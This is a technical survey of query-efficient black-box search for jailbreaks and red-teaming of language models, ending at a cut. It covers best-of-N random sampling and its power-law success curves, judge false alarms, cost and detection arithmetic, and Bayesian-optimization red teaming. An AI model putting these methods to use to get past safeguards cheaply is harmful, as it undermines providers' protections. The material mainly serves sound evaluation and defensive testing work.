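# Query-efficient black-box search and the cost of finding model vulnerabilities

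## What a search costs when only the model's replies are visible

Query-efficient black-box search means finding inputs on which a model fails while sending it as few messages as possible. Attackers use it to look for ways past a commercial language model's safeguards, and testers use it to find those ways before attackers do. Both usually lack access to the model's internals, so they choose each message based on the replies to earlier ones. A query is one message together with whatever the sender learns from the reply. Sometimes that is a full answer, but sometimes a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, stops the exchange, and the sender learns only that the message was blocked.

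A searcher with black-box access sees a model's replies but not its weights, internal scores or gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the output). Every query costs money, takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice the search. The query budget is the number of queries that a searcher can make or a defender permits. How much a searcher can find within that budget by choosing queries well matters to both sides, because a limit that stops an inefficient search may not be low enough to stop a more efficient one.

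A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the testing organisation FAR.AI. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, requiring an automatic way to turn any question into an input that draws out the answer an unrestricted model would give. A jailbreak that fails on a fifth of requests would meet only the FAR.AI definition.

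An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain that a request normally counts as a success if any of up to K replies passes the judge, which is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a reply is a failure of the safeguards. Both K and the judge can change the result greatly. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks on 150 pairings of request and model. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. On one target model, 31 of 50 replies simply returned the request, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

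### What the searcher is after

An attacker often needs only one failure from the model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, gives the attacker a fixed number of strategies and a fixed number of turns for each, and measures the probability of a jailbreak within that budget. Since successes after the first don't count, a sensible attacker pursues whatever looks most likely to work and stops at the first jailbreak.

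A developer's red team, by contrast, attacks a product in order to repair it, so it needs to find different flaws rather than many rewordings of the same one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) formalize this goal in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* as finding as many failing inputs as possible within a set number of queries, while keeping the inputs' similarity to one another below a cap. They measure similarity with Self-BLEU, a score that averages how much each text's wording overlaps with the rest of the set. Each failing input found makes similar inputs less useful, so the searcher has to leave a region while it is still yielding failures. Word overlap is a rough measure of what the red team cares about, since two inputs with no words in common can exploit the same weakness.

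Someone deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know how often it will fail on the traffic it gets. A search designed to find failures is a poor way to estimate that rate. If a tester picks 100 queries because they look dangerous and ten of them cause failures, 10% is not the failure rate on ordinary traffic, and the ten failures alone are not enough to work out what that rate is. To estimate it, the tester needs a random sample of the relevant queries, or at least a record of how likely each query was to enter the sample, so that over-represented queries can be given less weight.

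### Fixed, random and adaptive search

A search's candidates are the attacks or test inputs it may try. A fixed search works through a list written in advance. A random search draws candidates from a pool by chance. For example, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates from a pool of more than 100 million combinations of known techniques. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Some adaptive searches use a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the result of a query before it is sent.

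Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it queries the target repeatedly and adjusts to the replies, and static if it rewrites a prompt once without seeing a reply. A search that uses a language model to write its candidates can therefore still be static. The researchers left dynamic methods out of their first comparison because each one needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of prompts but not for thousands of candidates and hundreds of requests.

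Their own procedure still adapts in a weaker sense, because early results determine which candidates are tested further but don't change the candidates themselves. It tries each candidate on eight requests per domain and keeps testing only those that succeed on at least half. This requires no surrogate model and hardly any engineering, so it is a fairer baseline for a sophisticated search than testing every candidate in full.

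### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack has not improved. The average wait for a first success is 1/p, or 100 attempts, but half of all searchers would finish within 69, and one in twenty would still have nothing after almost 300. A searcher who repeats independent attempts learns nothing from failures, so the next attempt is no more likely to succeed. An adaptive search tries to raise p by using the results of earlier attempts.

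The chance that an attempt succeeds varies between real requests, so putting the average p into the formula overstates the success rate. Even this simple formula shows why an ASR means little without the number of attempts. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack's ASR was 32 percentage points higher than another's under the original settings. It was 50 points lower after they changed how many replies each attack could collect and how many separate lines of search the first attack could run. The experiment covered 50 requests on one small model and changed both settings at once, so it cannot separate their effects, but the ranking clearly depended on the budget.

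Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely, since the search continues until the judge labels a reply a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, 90 attempts against a model that never produced a jailbreak would yield at least one apparent success about 88% of the time. Missing 23.6% of real successes would raise the average number of attempts needed by roughly 31%. A searcher can guard against false alarms by retesting an apparent success on fresh requests, which takes more queries.

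The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a tester finds no failures. After n tests without a failure, the highest failure rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05. For small rates, r is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound for any confidence level, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With ten tests, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%; with a hundred tests, the figures are 2.95% and 3%. Carter and Woolson, writing about small drug trials, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small group was harmed.

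If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service that handled a million similar queries daily. This bound holds only for queries drawn in the same way as the test queries. An attacker who adapts does not draw at random from the tester's pool and may use queries from outside it, so a clean random test does not limit what that attacker can achieve.

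### What makes up the cost

An attack's success rate doesn't show how much of the search budget each success took. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, measures this by dividing the average budget used per request by the attack success rate (ASR). If an attack uses 50 queries per request and succeeds on a quarter of requests, it uses 200 queries per success, because the queries used on failed requests also count. *TRACE* then divides this figure by the same figure for the undefended model to show how many times more budget an attacker needs per success when the model is defended.

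To see where the money goes, it helps to break the cost into parts:

cost of a search ≈ (price per query × candidates tried × tests per candidate) + labour + cost of being detected.

The product in brackets comes from Timm and colleagues, who use it to put a dollar price on a universal jailbreak. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working ones are. If one in 50 works, a random search tries about 50 on average. The product also includes the number of tests per candidate, because a jailbreak that works once may have done so by chance. At the error rates Timm and colleagues chose, telling a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time takes 103 tests.

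Suppose one candidate in 50 works, each query costs two cents, and a full check takes 100 queries. A searcher who checks every candidate in full spends about 50 × 100 × $0.02, or $100, to find one that works. If the searcher instead tries each candidate on eight queries first and continues only with the one in ten that does well, the average falls to 8 + 0.1 × 92 = 17.2 queries per candidate. The total cost falls to about $17, provided that the screen does not reject the working candidate. If a surrogate model then doubles the share of working candidates among those tried, the cost halves to about $9.

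Labour and detection are outside the brackets and harder to price. Clymer and colleagues measure both in time. In the safety case they describe, a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many hours each member spends per request fulfilled. Because constant bans would disrupt the test, the developer only tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team sets the penalty by working out how long it takes to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Treating detection as extra labour is a reasonable approximation when an attacker can return under another name, but a poor one when they face arrest.

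Adaptive search mainly affects the number of candidates tried and the number of tests each receives. It cannot lower the provider's price per query, and it often adds other expenses. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with equal numbers of replies can differ greatly in computation, because one also runs auxiliary models to write and grade its attempts. Automation could increase or reduce labour, since it saves a person from writing prompts but somebody has to build and run it. Fewer queries should mean less exposure, but adaptive searches also tend to send runs of related queries, which may be easier to link than scattered random ones.

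The value of adaptation therefore depends on which term is largest. A tenfold cut in the number of queries saves little when each one costs a fraction of a cent and nobody is monitoring them, but it may determine whether the search can finish if the provider closes the account after a few suspicious messages.

### History

Early work on limiting queries attacked classifiers rather than chatbots. Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, studied spam filters, where each query means sending an email and perhaps losing an account. Their Bayesian optimization, which fits a surrogate model to past results and uses it to pick the next query, needed 16 queries in one setting where random search needed over 400. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked an image classifier with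 slightly altered pictures and varied how much the attacker could see. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned the probability of every label, 49,624 when it returned only the top label with its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned the top label alone. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial image service then charged, the median attack would cost about $28 with every probability visible and about $6,500 with only the top label. Hiding the probabilities made the attack over 200 times more expensive, but 90% of the label-only attacks still succeeded.

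*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) counted queries in the same way for attacks on language models. In its method, one language model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the first model receives the result before proposing another prompt. Successful runs took an average of 10 queries against the open model Vicuna and 23.7 against GPT-4. An earlier method that used the model's gradients took about 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna. The target models are long out of date, but the paper made query count a standard part of comparing attacks.

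The "twenty queries" in the title refers only to successful runs. Each run could use up to 90 queries, and failed runs used all of them. Dividing total queries by successes, as *TRACE* does, gives about 22 queries per jailbreak for Vicuna, where 88% of requests succeeded, and about 120 for GPT-4, where 48% did. For Llama 2, where only 4% succeeded, it gives about 2,200, compared with the 56 that Chao and colleagues report per successful run. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from adaptation. The method split the 90 queries across 30 parallel conversations of at most three attempts each, so each conversation had at most two rounds of feedback.

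## Repeated random sampling and the growth of success with attempts

Best-of-N sampling is one of the simplest searches an attacker can run, so it is the baseline that any adaptive search has to beat. The attacker sends random variants of a harmful request, and a judge scores each reply, until the judge reports a jailbreak or N attempts run out. The variants don't depend on earlier replies, so the attacker needs no surrogate model and can send many queries at once.

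Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Their text variants changed letters and capitals at random but left the request readable. When they sent each request once, without changes, the ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6%. It rose to 41% with 100 random variants per request and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts gave an ASR of 50% at a cost of $9, and 10,000 attempts gave 89%. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but later work still builds on how success grew with the number of attempts.

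Over 500 attempts, random variants of a text reached 3.5 to 22 times the attack success rate of resending the same text unchanged, depending on the model. But the successful variants did not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text variant another 100 times, only about 30% of the replies were harmful on average.

They also found no pattern in which variants succeeded, and an adaptive search needs such a pattern to learn from. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) did find one inside small open models. A linear formula applied to a model's internal activations before it replied explained 69% of the variance in how well different variants of the same request worked. A black-box searcher cannot see those activations. Most of Biroli's variants also added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing letters, so the pattern may be weaker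 for variants that an outside attacker could send.

Hughes and colleagues reduced the number of attempts much further by adding the same text, prepared beforehand, to every request. On four models, this cut the attempts needed to match the ASR of 6,000 ordinary attempts by a factor of 17 to 85. The comparison leaves out the queries used to prepare the text, so a searcher saves queries overall only by reusing it on enough requests.

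### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the growth in ASR well:

−log(ASR) ≈ cN^(−s),

where c and s are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests that are still unbroken. The formula then means that this share shrinks by the same factor every time N grows tenfold. If s is 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many requests unbroken.

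This is far slower than the exponential fall, (1 − p)^N, that the fixed-p formula predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that the failure rate on each individual request did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only when they averaged over requests of unequal difficulty. Sampling succeeds early on the easy requests, and from then on the average depends on the hard ones.

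In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the number of attempts needed for a jailbreak often varied by several orders of magnitude between requests. The order of difficulty was similar for most pairs of models, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, so a searcher could use results from one model to guess which requests will need many attempts on another.

To see how unequal difficulty changes the curve, suppose that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Its density is

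p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A request with success rate p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this probability raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, and integrating over all values of p gives

average failure after N attempts = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

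For large N, this is approximately a constant times N^(−a). A smaller a means that more requests have success rates close to zero, so failures fall more slowly as N grows.

When a is 1, the expression simplifies to b/(b + N), which is easy to compare with the fixed-p formula. The table gives the share of requests broken after different numbers of attempts, with a mean success rate per attempt of 1% in every column.

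| Attempts | Every request at p = 0.01 | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.4, 39.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 48% | 38% |
| 400 | 98% | 80% | 62% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 89% |

A single-attempt test cannot distinguish these cases, yet a thorough search takes far more attempts in one than in the other. Breaking 99% of requests takes 459 attempts per request if they are all equally hard and 9,801 under Beta(1, 99). The average number of attempts needed for a success is 100 with p fixed at 0.01, but it is infinite under Beta(1, 99) because the hardest requests take so many attempts that they dominate any average. Even under Beta(1, 99), half of the requests break within 99 attempts.

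Because requests differ in difficulty, a run of failures is also evidence that a request is a hard one. If per-attempt success rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution across requests, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 1% to about 0.5% after 90 failures and 0.2% after 400. An attacker who needs an answer to only one of several requests should therefore switch to another at some point, which is already a simple form of adaptive search.

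The power law does not require a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, failures fall as N^(−a) if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(a−1). This explains an exception in the original data, where failures on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of requests with success rates near zero to slow the average decline in failures.

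### Forecasting large N from a small sample

If the success rates follow a known distribution, a tester can estimate it from a few attempts per request and calculate how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues used a simpler method, fitting a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolating it. Their forecasts for 7,200 or 10,000 attempts differed from the measured attack success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

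Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast from only 100 attempts per request. They count the successes on each request and find the values of a and b that make those counts most likely. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured ASR after n attempts and uses only a to extend it to N:

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^a.

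For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of requests and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the 159 HarmBench requests, with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The forecasts of ASR at 1,000 attempts had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive forecast, which put each request's observed success rate into the fixed-p formula, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although the request's true success rate could be almost 3%. Measuring the ASR at 1,000 attempts directly would take up to 159,000 queries, so forecasting it from 15,900 reduces the number of queries by up to 90%.

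The average error makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. In five of the 12 combinations the true ASR was above 98%, which made a large error unlikely. The mean error in the other seven was about 2.3 points. The largest was about 6 points, when the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected 17.5% of requests to remain safe, but only 11.4% did.

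The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target ASR. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests, and the true number was 484. Two other predictions missed by 12% and 19%. These estimates apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge in the test. A different mix of requests would have different values of a and b, even on the same model.

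### Whether the power law holds

Biroli disputes that the exponent is fixed. In this account, success rates across requests follow a distribution close to log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The density of a log-normal distribution shrinks faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. The failure rate therefore falls faster than any fixed power of N, with an exponent that rises roughly in proportion to log N.

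Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests and 10,000 attempts per request. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the remaining failures when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% when it is 2.

Biroli then fitted several curves to results from up to 100 variants and extrapolated them to 10,000. On two models, the log-normal curve's predictions of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues. The result held under a stricter judge and when two judges had to agree. Across these sets of labels, a plain power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20.

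This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that the new method can forecast from fewer replies. Biroli collected 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as in the run the fit was predicting. The two methods were also equally accurate up to about 300 attempts on one of the models. Feng and colleagues extended their data only tenfold, to 1,000 attempts, so their errors were small in that range but could be larger beyond it.

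If the exponent rises, forecasts that hold it fixed should underestimate the attacker's success rate. Of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues, nine were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues also consistently underestimated the final ASR on the models that were easiest to break. They blame this partly on their resampling method, which assigned a success rate of zero to requests on which no attack had succeeded. When they replaced the zeros with small positive rates, several forecasts improved, but two forecasts for image inputs were 26 and 32 points too high. Until the shape of the curve is known for current commercial models, developers should treat a power-law forecast far beyond the measured range as more likely to be too low than too high.

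The dispute extends to what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding adversarial text to a request can change the slow power law into a much faster exponential fall:

failure after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The exponential term appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing on each attempt. Halder and colleagues attribute this minimum to attacks that are strong relative to the model's safety training. In their experiments, the curve for a small Llama model deviated from a power law under attack, while the curve for a stronger commercial model stayed close to one.

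Biroli argues that a crossover of this kind can come from the finite size of the test set. Once the attack has broken nearly every other request, the average failure rate depends mostly on the hardest one, whose failure probability falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Under Beta(1, 99), the hardest of 100 requests has an average success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt, so the curve would turn exponential at around 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 requests, it would do so at around 100,000.

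To check this, Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The turn to exponential growth came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set causes it. If there were a true minimum failure rate, the turn would stop moving once the set was large enough. Biroli's experiment did not use the added adversarial text that Halder and colleagues studied, so test-set size is another possible explanation for their result, but the experiment does not rule out theirs. Repeating the strong attack on test sets of different sizes would help distinguish the two explanations. Comparing weak and strong attacks on the same requests would not, because a stronger attack also raises the success rate on the hardest request and so makes the turn come earlier under both explanations.

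### Attempts that are not really different

All these curves assume that N attempts are N different chances to succeed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one arm of their own experiment broke this assumption. The attack sent the same text every time, and the target model ran with a fixed random seed and at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word at each step. The 100 attempts were therefore the same attempt repeated 100 times, apart from small numerical differences caused by how the hardware grouped the queries. Each reply was a real model output, so reading the replies would not have revealed the problem.

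The standard formula cannot detect this fault either. If k of M stored replies to a request are successes, the chance that a random selection of N replies includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes among 100 replies, for instance, a selection of ten has a 19% chance of including one. This is always correct as a statement about the stored replies. It describes a real attacker's chances only if the replies came from attempts that could have turned out differently.

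Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, reran the whole experiment, and proposed checking the number of distinct replies to each request divided by the number of attempts. In their main corrected runs, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio means that later attempts added little information, but not necessarily that the experiment is faulty, since a safeguard classifier may return the same refusal message every time it blocks something. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, sending that input 100 times reveals no more about the classifier than sending it once.

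Hughes and colleagues found that at temperature 0, sending an unchanged text request 500 times barely raised the ASR, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random variants still worked because the changing input made the attempts differ, though the ASR for text was 0.7 to 27.7 points lower than at temperature 1.

Attempts can also be partly dependent. Suppose that half of all variants never work and the other half work 2% of the time, so the average success rate is 1%. Sending 100 different variants once each succeeds 63% of the time. Picking one variant and sending it 100 times succeeds only 43% of the time, because half the time the chosen variant never works. A tester who reports "100 attempts" without giving the number of different inputs could be describing either search. A test that relies on repeats would understate the risk from an attacker who varies the input.

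### Judge errors that accumulate

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, which also distorts comparisons between search methods. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success in 18% of ten-attempt searches and 87% of hundred-attempt searches. An adaptive search that stops after ten queries has far fewer chances to benefit from these errors than a random search with 100, so scoring both with the same imperfect judge can hide a real reduction in the number of queries needed. The bias can also favor the adaptive search, because a search that uses the judge's scores as feedback may learn to elicit replies that the judge misclassifies, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.

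The 87% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Suppose instead that all the false alarms come from a tenth of the requests, where the judge is wrong 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 2%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of requests have a false success. To correct an ASR, the tester therefore needs to know how errors vary between requests, just as predicting the effect of more attempts requires more than an average success rate.

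Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter after many attempts. They sent 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times each to the older model Llama 2. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases reported a success on every request. A trained classifier reported successes on 80% of requests, and a language model that graded the content of the answers reported successes on 50%. When the researchers read the answers informally, they found successes on about 42%.

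False alarms can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. A judge that wrongly flags a constant share of harmless replies gives every request a minimum apparent success rate, even requests the model would never answer. Measured failures must then eventually fall exponentially with the number of attempts, the same pattern that Halder and colleagues attribute to strong attacks. A crossover in measured failures could therefore come partly from the judge, even with an unlimited number of requests.

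This concern arose in practice in Biroli's data, where one judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind human audit of 500 replies from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The turn to exponential growth on that model came at about 100 attempts with the first judge, but lay beyond the 10,000 attempts that Biroli ran with the second.

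Correcting false successes after the search has ended can make the measured ASR too low. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand and changed the false successes to failures. But the search had already stopped at those replies, so the affected requests never received their remaining attempts. This created an artificial plateau in the ASR of two models at large N. The researchers had tried to limit these early stops by ignoring replies of 50 words or fewer and replies that mostly repeated the request. Resuming the search whenever a reviewer rejects a success would be a more complete solution, but a person would have to check results while the search is running.

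Even a correctly judged success may be worth little to an attacker. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 67 of 100 requests produced at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful, but only 24 produced one specific enough to act on. Scoring the best of 100 replies against a low threshold quickly gives a high ASR, but a useful answer may take several times as many queries as a recorded success.

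## Bayesian optimization: Bayesian red teaming and its successors

A searcher who samples at random can learn from failed attempts that a request is hard, but not which variant to try next. Bayesian optimization chooses the next input by assuming that similar inputs get similar results. Where this holds, one query gives information about many inputs that the searcher never sends. The method runs in a loop:

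1. A language model turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together.
2. The searcher queries a few candidates at random, and a judge scores the replies.
3. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, fits these scores and predicts the score of every untried candidate, along with its uncertainty.
4. An acquisition function turns each prediction into a number for how useful that query would be.
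5. The searcher queries the candidate with the highest number, adds the result to the data and returns to step 3.

### Predicting a result before paying for it

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between the scores of any two candidates, which usually shrinks as their embeddings get further apart. If the mean is 0 before any queries, then after some queries with results y the prediction for an untried candidate x is a normal distribution with

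mean μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here k(x, x) is the candidate's variance before any queries, k is the list of covariances between x and the inputs already queried, K is the matrix of covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each result.

Suppose every candidate starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first query returns a noiseless score of 1. For a candidate whose correlation with the first input is c, the formulas then reduce to a mean of c and a variance of 1 − c². A close candidate with a correlation of 0.8 gets a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. A distant one with a correlation of 0.1 gets a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, so it is almost as uncertain as it was before the query.

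The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, f⁺, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)] = (μ − f⁺)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − f⁺)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. *Soft Reasoning* (2025), which applies Bayesian optimization to improving a model's answers to ordinary questions, uses expected improvement because this formula takes almost no computation.

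In the example, the close candidate has an expected improvement of 0.153 and the distant one 0.099, so the search tries the close one. If it scores 0, another candidate with a correlation of 0.8 to both queried inputs then has a mean of 0.44 and an expected improvement of 0.042. The expected improvement is 0.091 for a candidate with a correlation of 0.1 to both, so the search moves away from that region after a single low score.

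Noise slows this learning. If each result had a noise variance of 1, the first score would raise the close candidate's mean only to 0.4 and leave its variance at 0.68. Jailbreak results can be very noisy, because a variant that succeeds once often fails when the searcher sends it again.

### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues built Bayesian red teaming on this loop. Their search starts with a pool of 63,000 to a million possible messages, drawn from existing datasets or a language model. It sends the model 50 random messages from the pool, then chooses ten at a time until the query budget runs out. A classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure.

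To avoid collecting rewordings of one failure, the search maximizes

judge's score − λ × similarity,

where similarity is the Self-BLEU word overlap between the candidate and the failures already found. Computing the overlap takes no queries, so the Gaussian process has to predict only the judge's score. The search raises the penalty weight λ by 1% whenever the failures are more alike than the cap allows, and lowers it by about 1% when they are comfortably below the cap.

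Ordinary expected improvement suits a search for the single worst reply, but a red team wants many failures. Once the search has found a reply that scores 0.9, expected improvement assigns almost no value to a candidate with a predicted score of 0.3, although its reply would also be a failure. Lee and colleagues therefore cap past scores at 0 when they calculate the best result so far.

Choosing ten messages at once can also produce near-copies, because the search picks all ten before any replies arrive. To avoid this, it takes the 200 candidates with the highest expected improvement, starts the batch with the best one, and repeatedly adds whichever candidate makes the determinant of the batch's predicted covariance matrix largest. For two candidates with variance 1 and correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is close to 0 for near-copies and 1 for unrelated messages.

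Fitting the surrogate takes longer as results accumulate, because the time to invert K grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues fit the surrogate to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be far apart. On one pool, a search of 20,000 queries took three hours on a single graphics processor.

A second version of the search can also change up to three words in a message. One Gaussian process predicts how high each message could score after editing, and another predicts the scores of the edited messages. This version took 13 hours on the same pool.

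Lee and colleagues compared the method with four baselines. One drew messages at random, and another sent the messages that a classifier rated most offensive, without learning from the replies. The other two used a language model to write new messages, one by showing it examples from the pool and the other by fine-tuning it on messages that had caused failures. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 queries that caused a failure in BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot. It includes only the fine-tuned model to represent the two language-model baselines.

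| Pool and number of messages | Random | Surrogate | Classifier alone | Surrogate and classifier | Fine-tuned generator | Surrogate with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom, 1 million | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 39.1 |
| Questions written by OPT-66B, 500,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 conversations, 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 44.0 |
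| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue, 63,000 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |

On the Bloom pool, the editing version found over three times as many failures as the best baseline, and its failures overlapped less in wording. The 20,000-query count favors the two baselines that write new messages, because it excludes the million queries they first need to get the target's replies to the whole pool.

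But some of this threefold gain may come from having more inputs to choose from rather than from the surrogate, because none of the four baselines edits messages at random. A cleaner test compares the surrogate's choices with random choices from the same pool, and there the surrogate found between 2 and 13 times as many failures. The classifier alone did better than the surrogate alone on three of the five pools, so a searcher who can already guess well which inputs are dangerous may gain little from learning during the search.

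Pool size also limits how many failures selection can find. Randomly chosen messages from the ConvAI2 pool fail 1.1% of the time, which implies that the pool holds about 1,300 failing messages. The failure rate for any 20,000 selected messages therefore cannot exceed about 6.4%. The search reached 4.8%, so it had already found roughly three-quarters of the failing messages. Editing removes this limit by creating messages outside the pool.

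The method also worked on other targets, but its gains were less consistent. On GODEL, another open chatbot, the best editing version and the fine-tuned generator both reached about 54% on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, although the failures found by the generator were much more alike. Against Marv, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the classifier baseline reached 85.4% in 5,000 queries, while the surrogate alone reached 76.3% and the two together reached 88.1%. With Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the share of prompts that produced sexual images rose from 5.5% with random choice to 27.6% with the surrogate and 71.3% with editing.

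To see whether the search had exploited the judge's mistakes, Lee and colleagues asked human raters to check 500 test cases from each of three methods on the ConvAI2 pool. The raters found 186 failures from the editing version and 48 from each of the two methods that write new messages. They agreed with 58.5% of the judge's flags for the editing version, and with 28.1% and 38.2% for the others. The surrogate's advantage therefore held up in this test, although the raters rejected more than 40% of the failures the judge had flagged for the editing version.

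These target models are now old, and most of the failures were offensive replies, which an ordinary rater can recognize. The experiments did not test whether the method finds expert-level misuse, such as useful help with a chemical weapon. Those failures are harder to search for because the judge needs expertise and the target may refuse almost everything.

### What the theory guarantees

The first proof of how quickly such a search improves came from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Their algorithm, GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), replaces expected improvement with

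μ(x) + √β × s(x),

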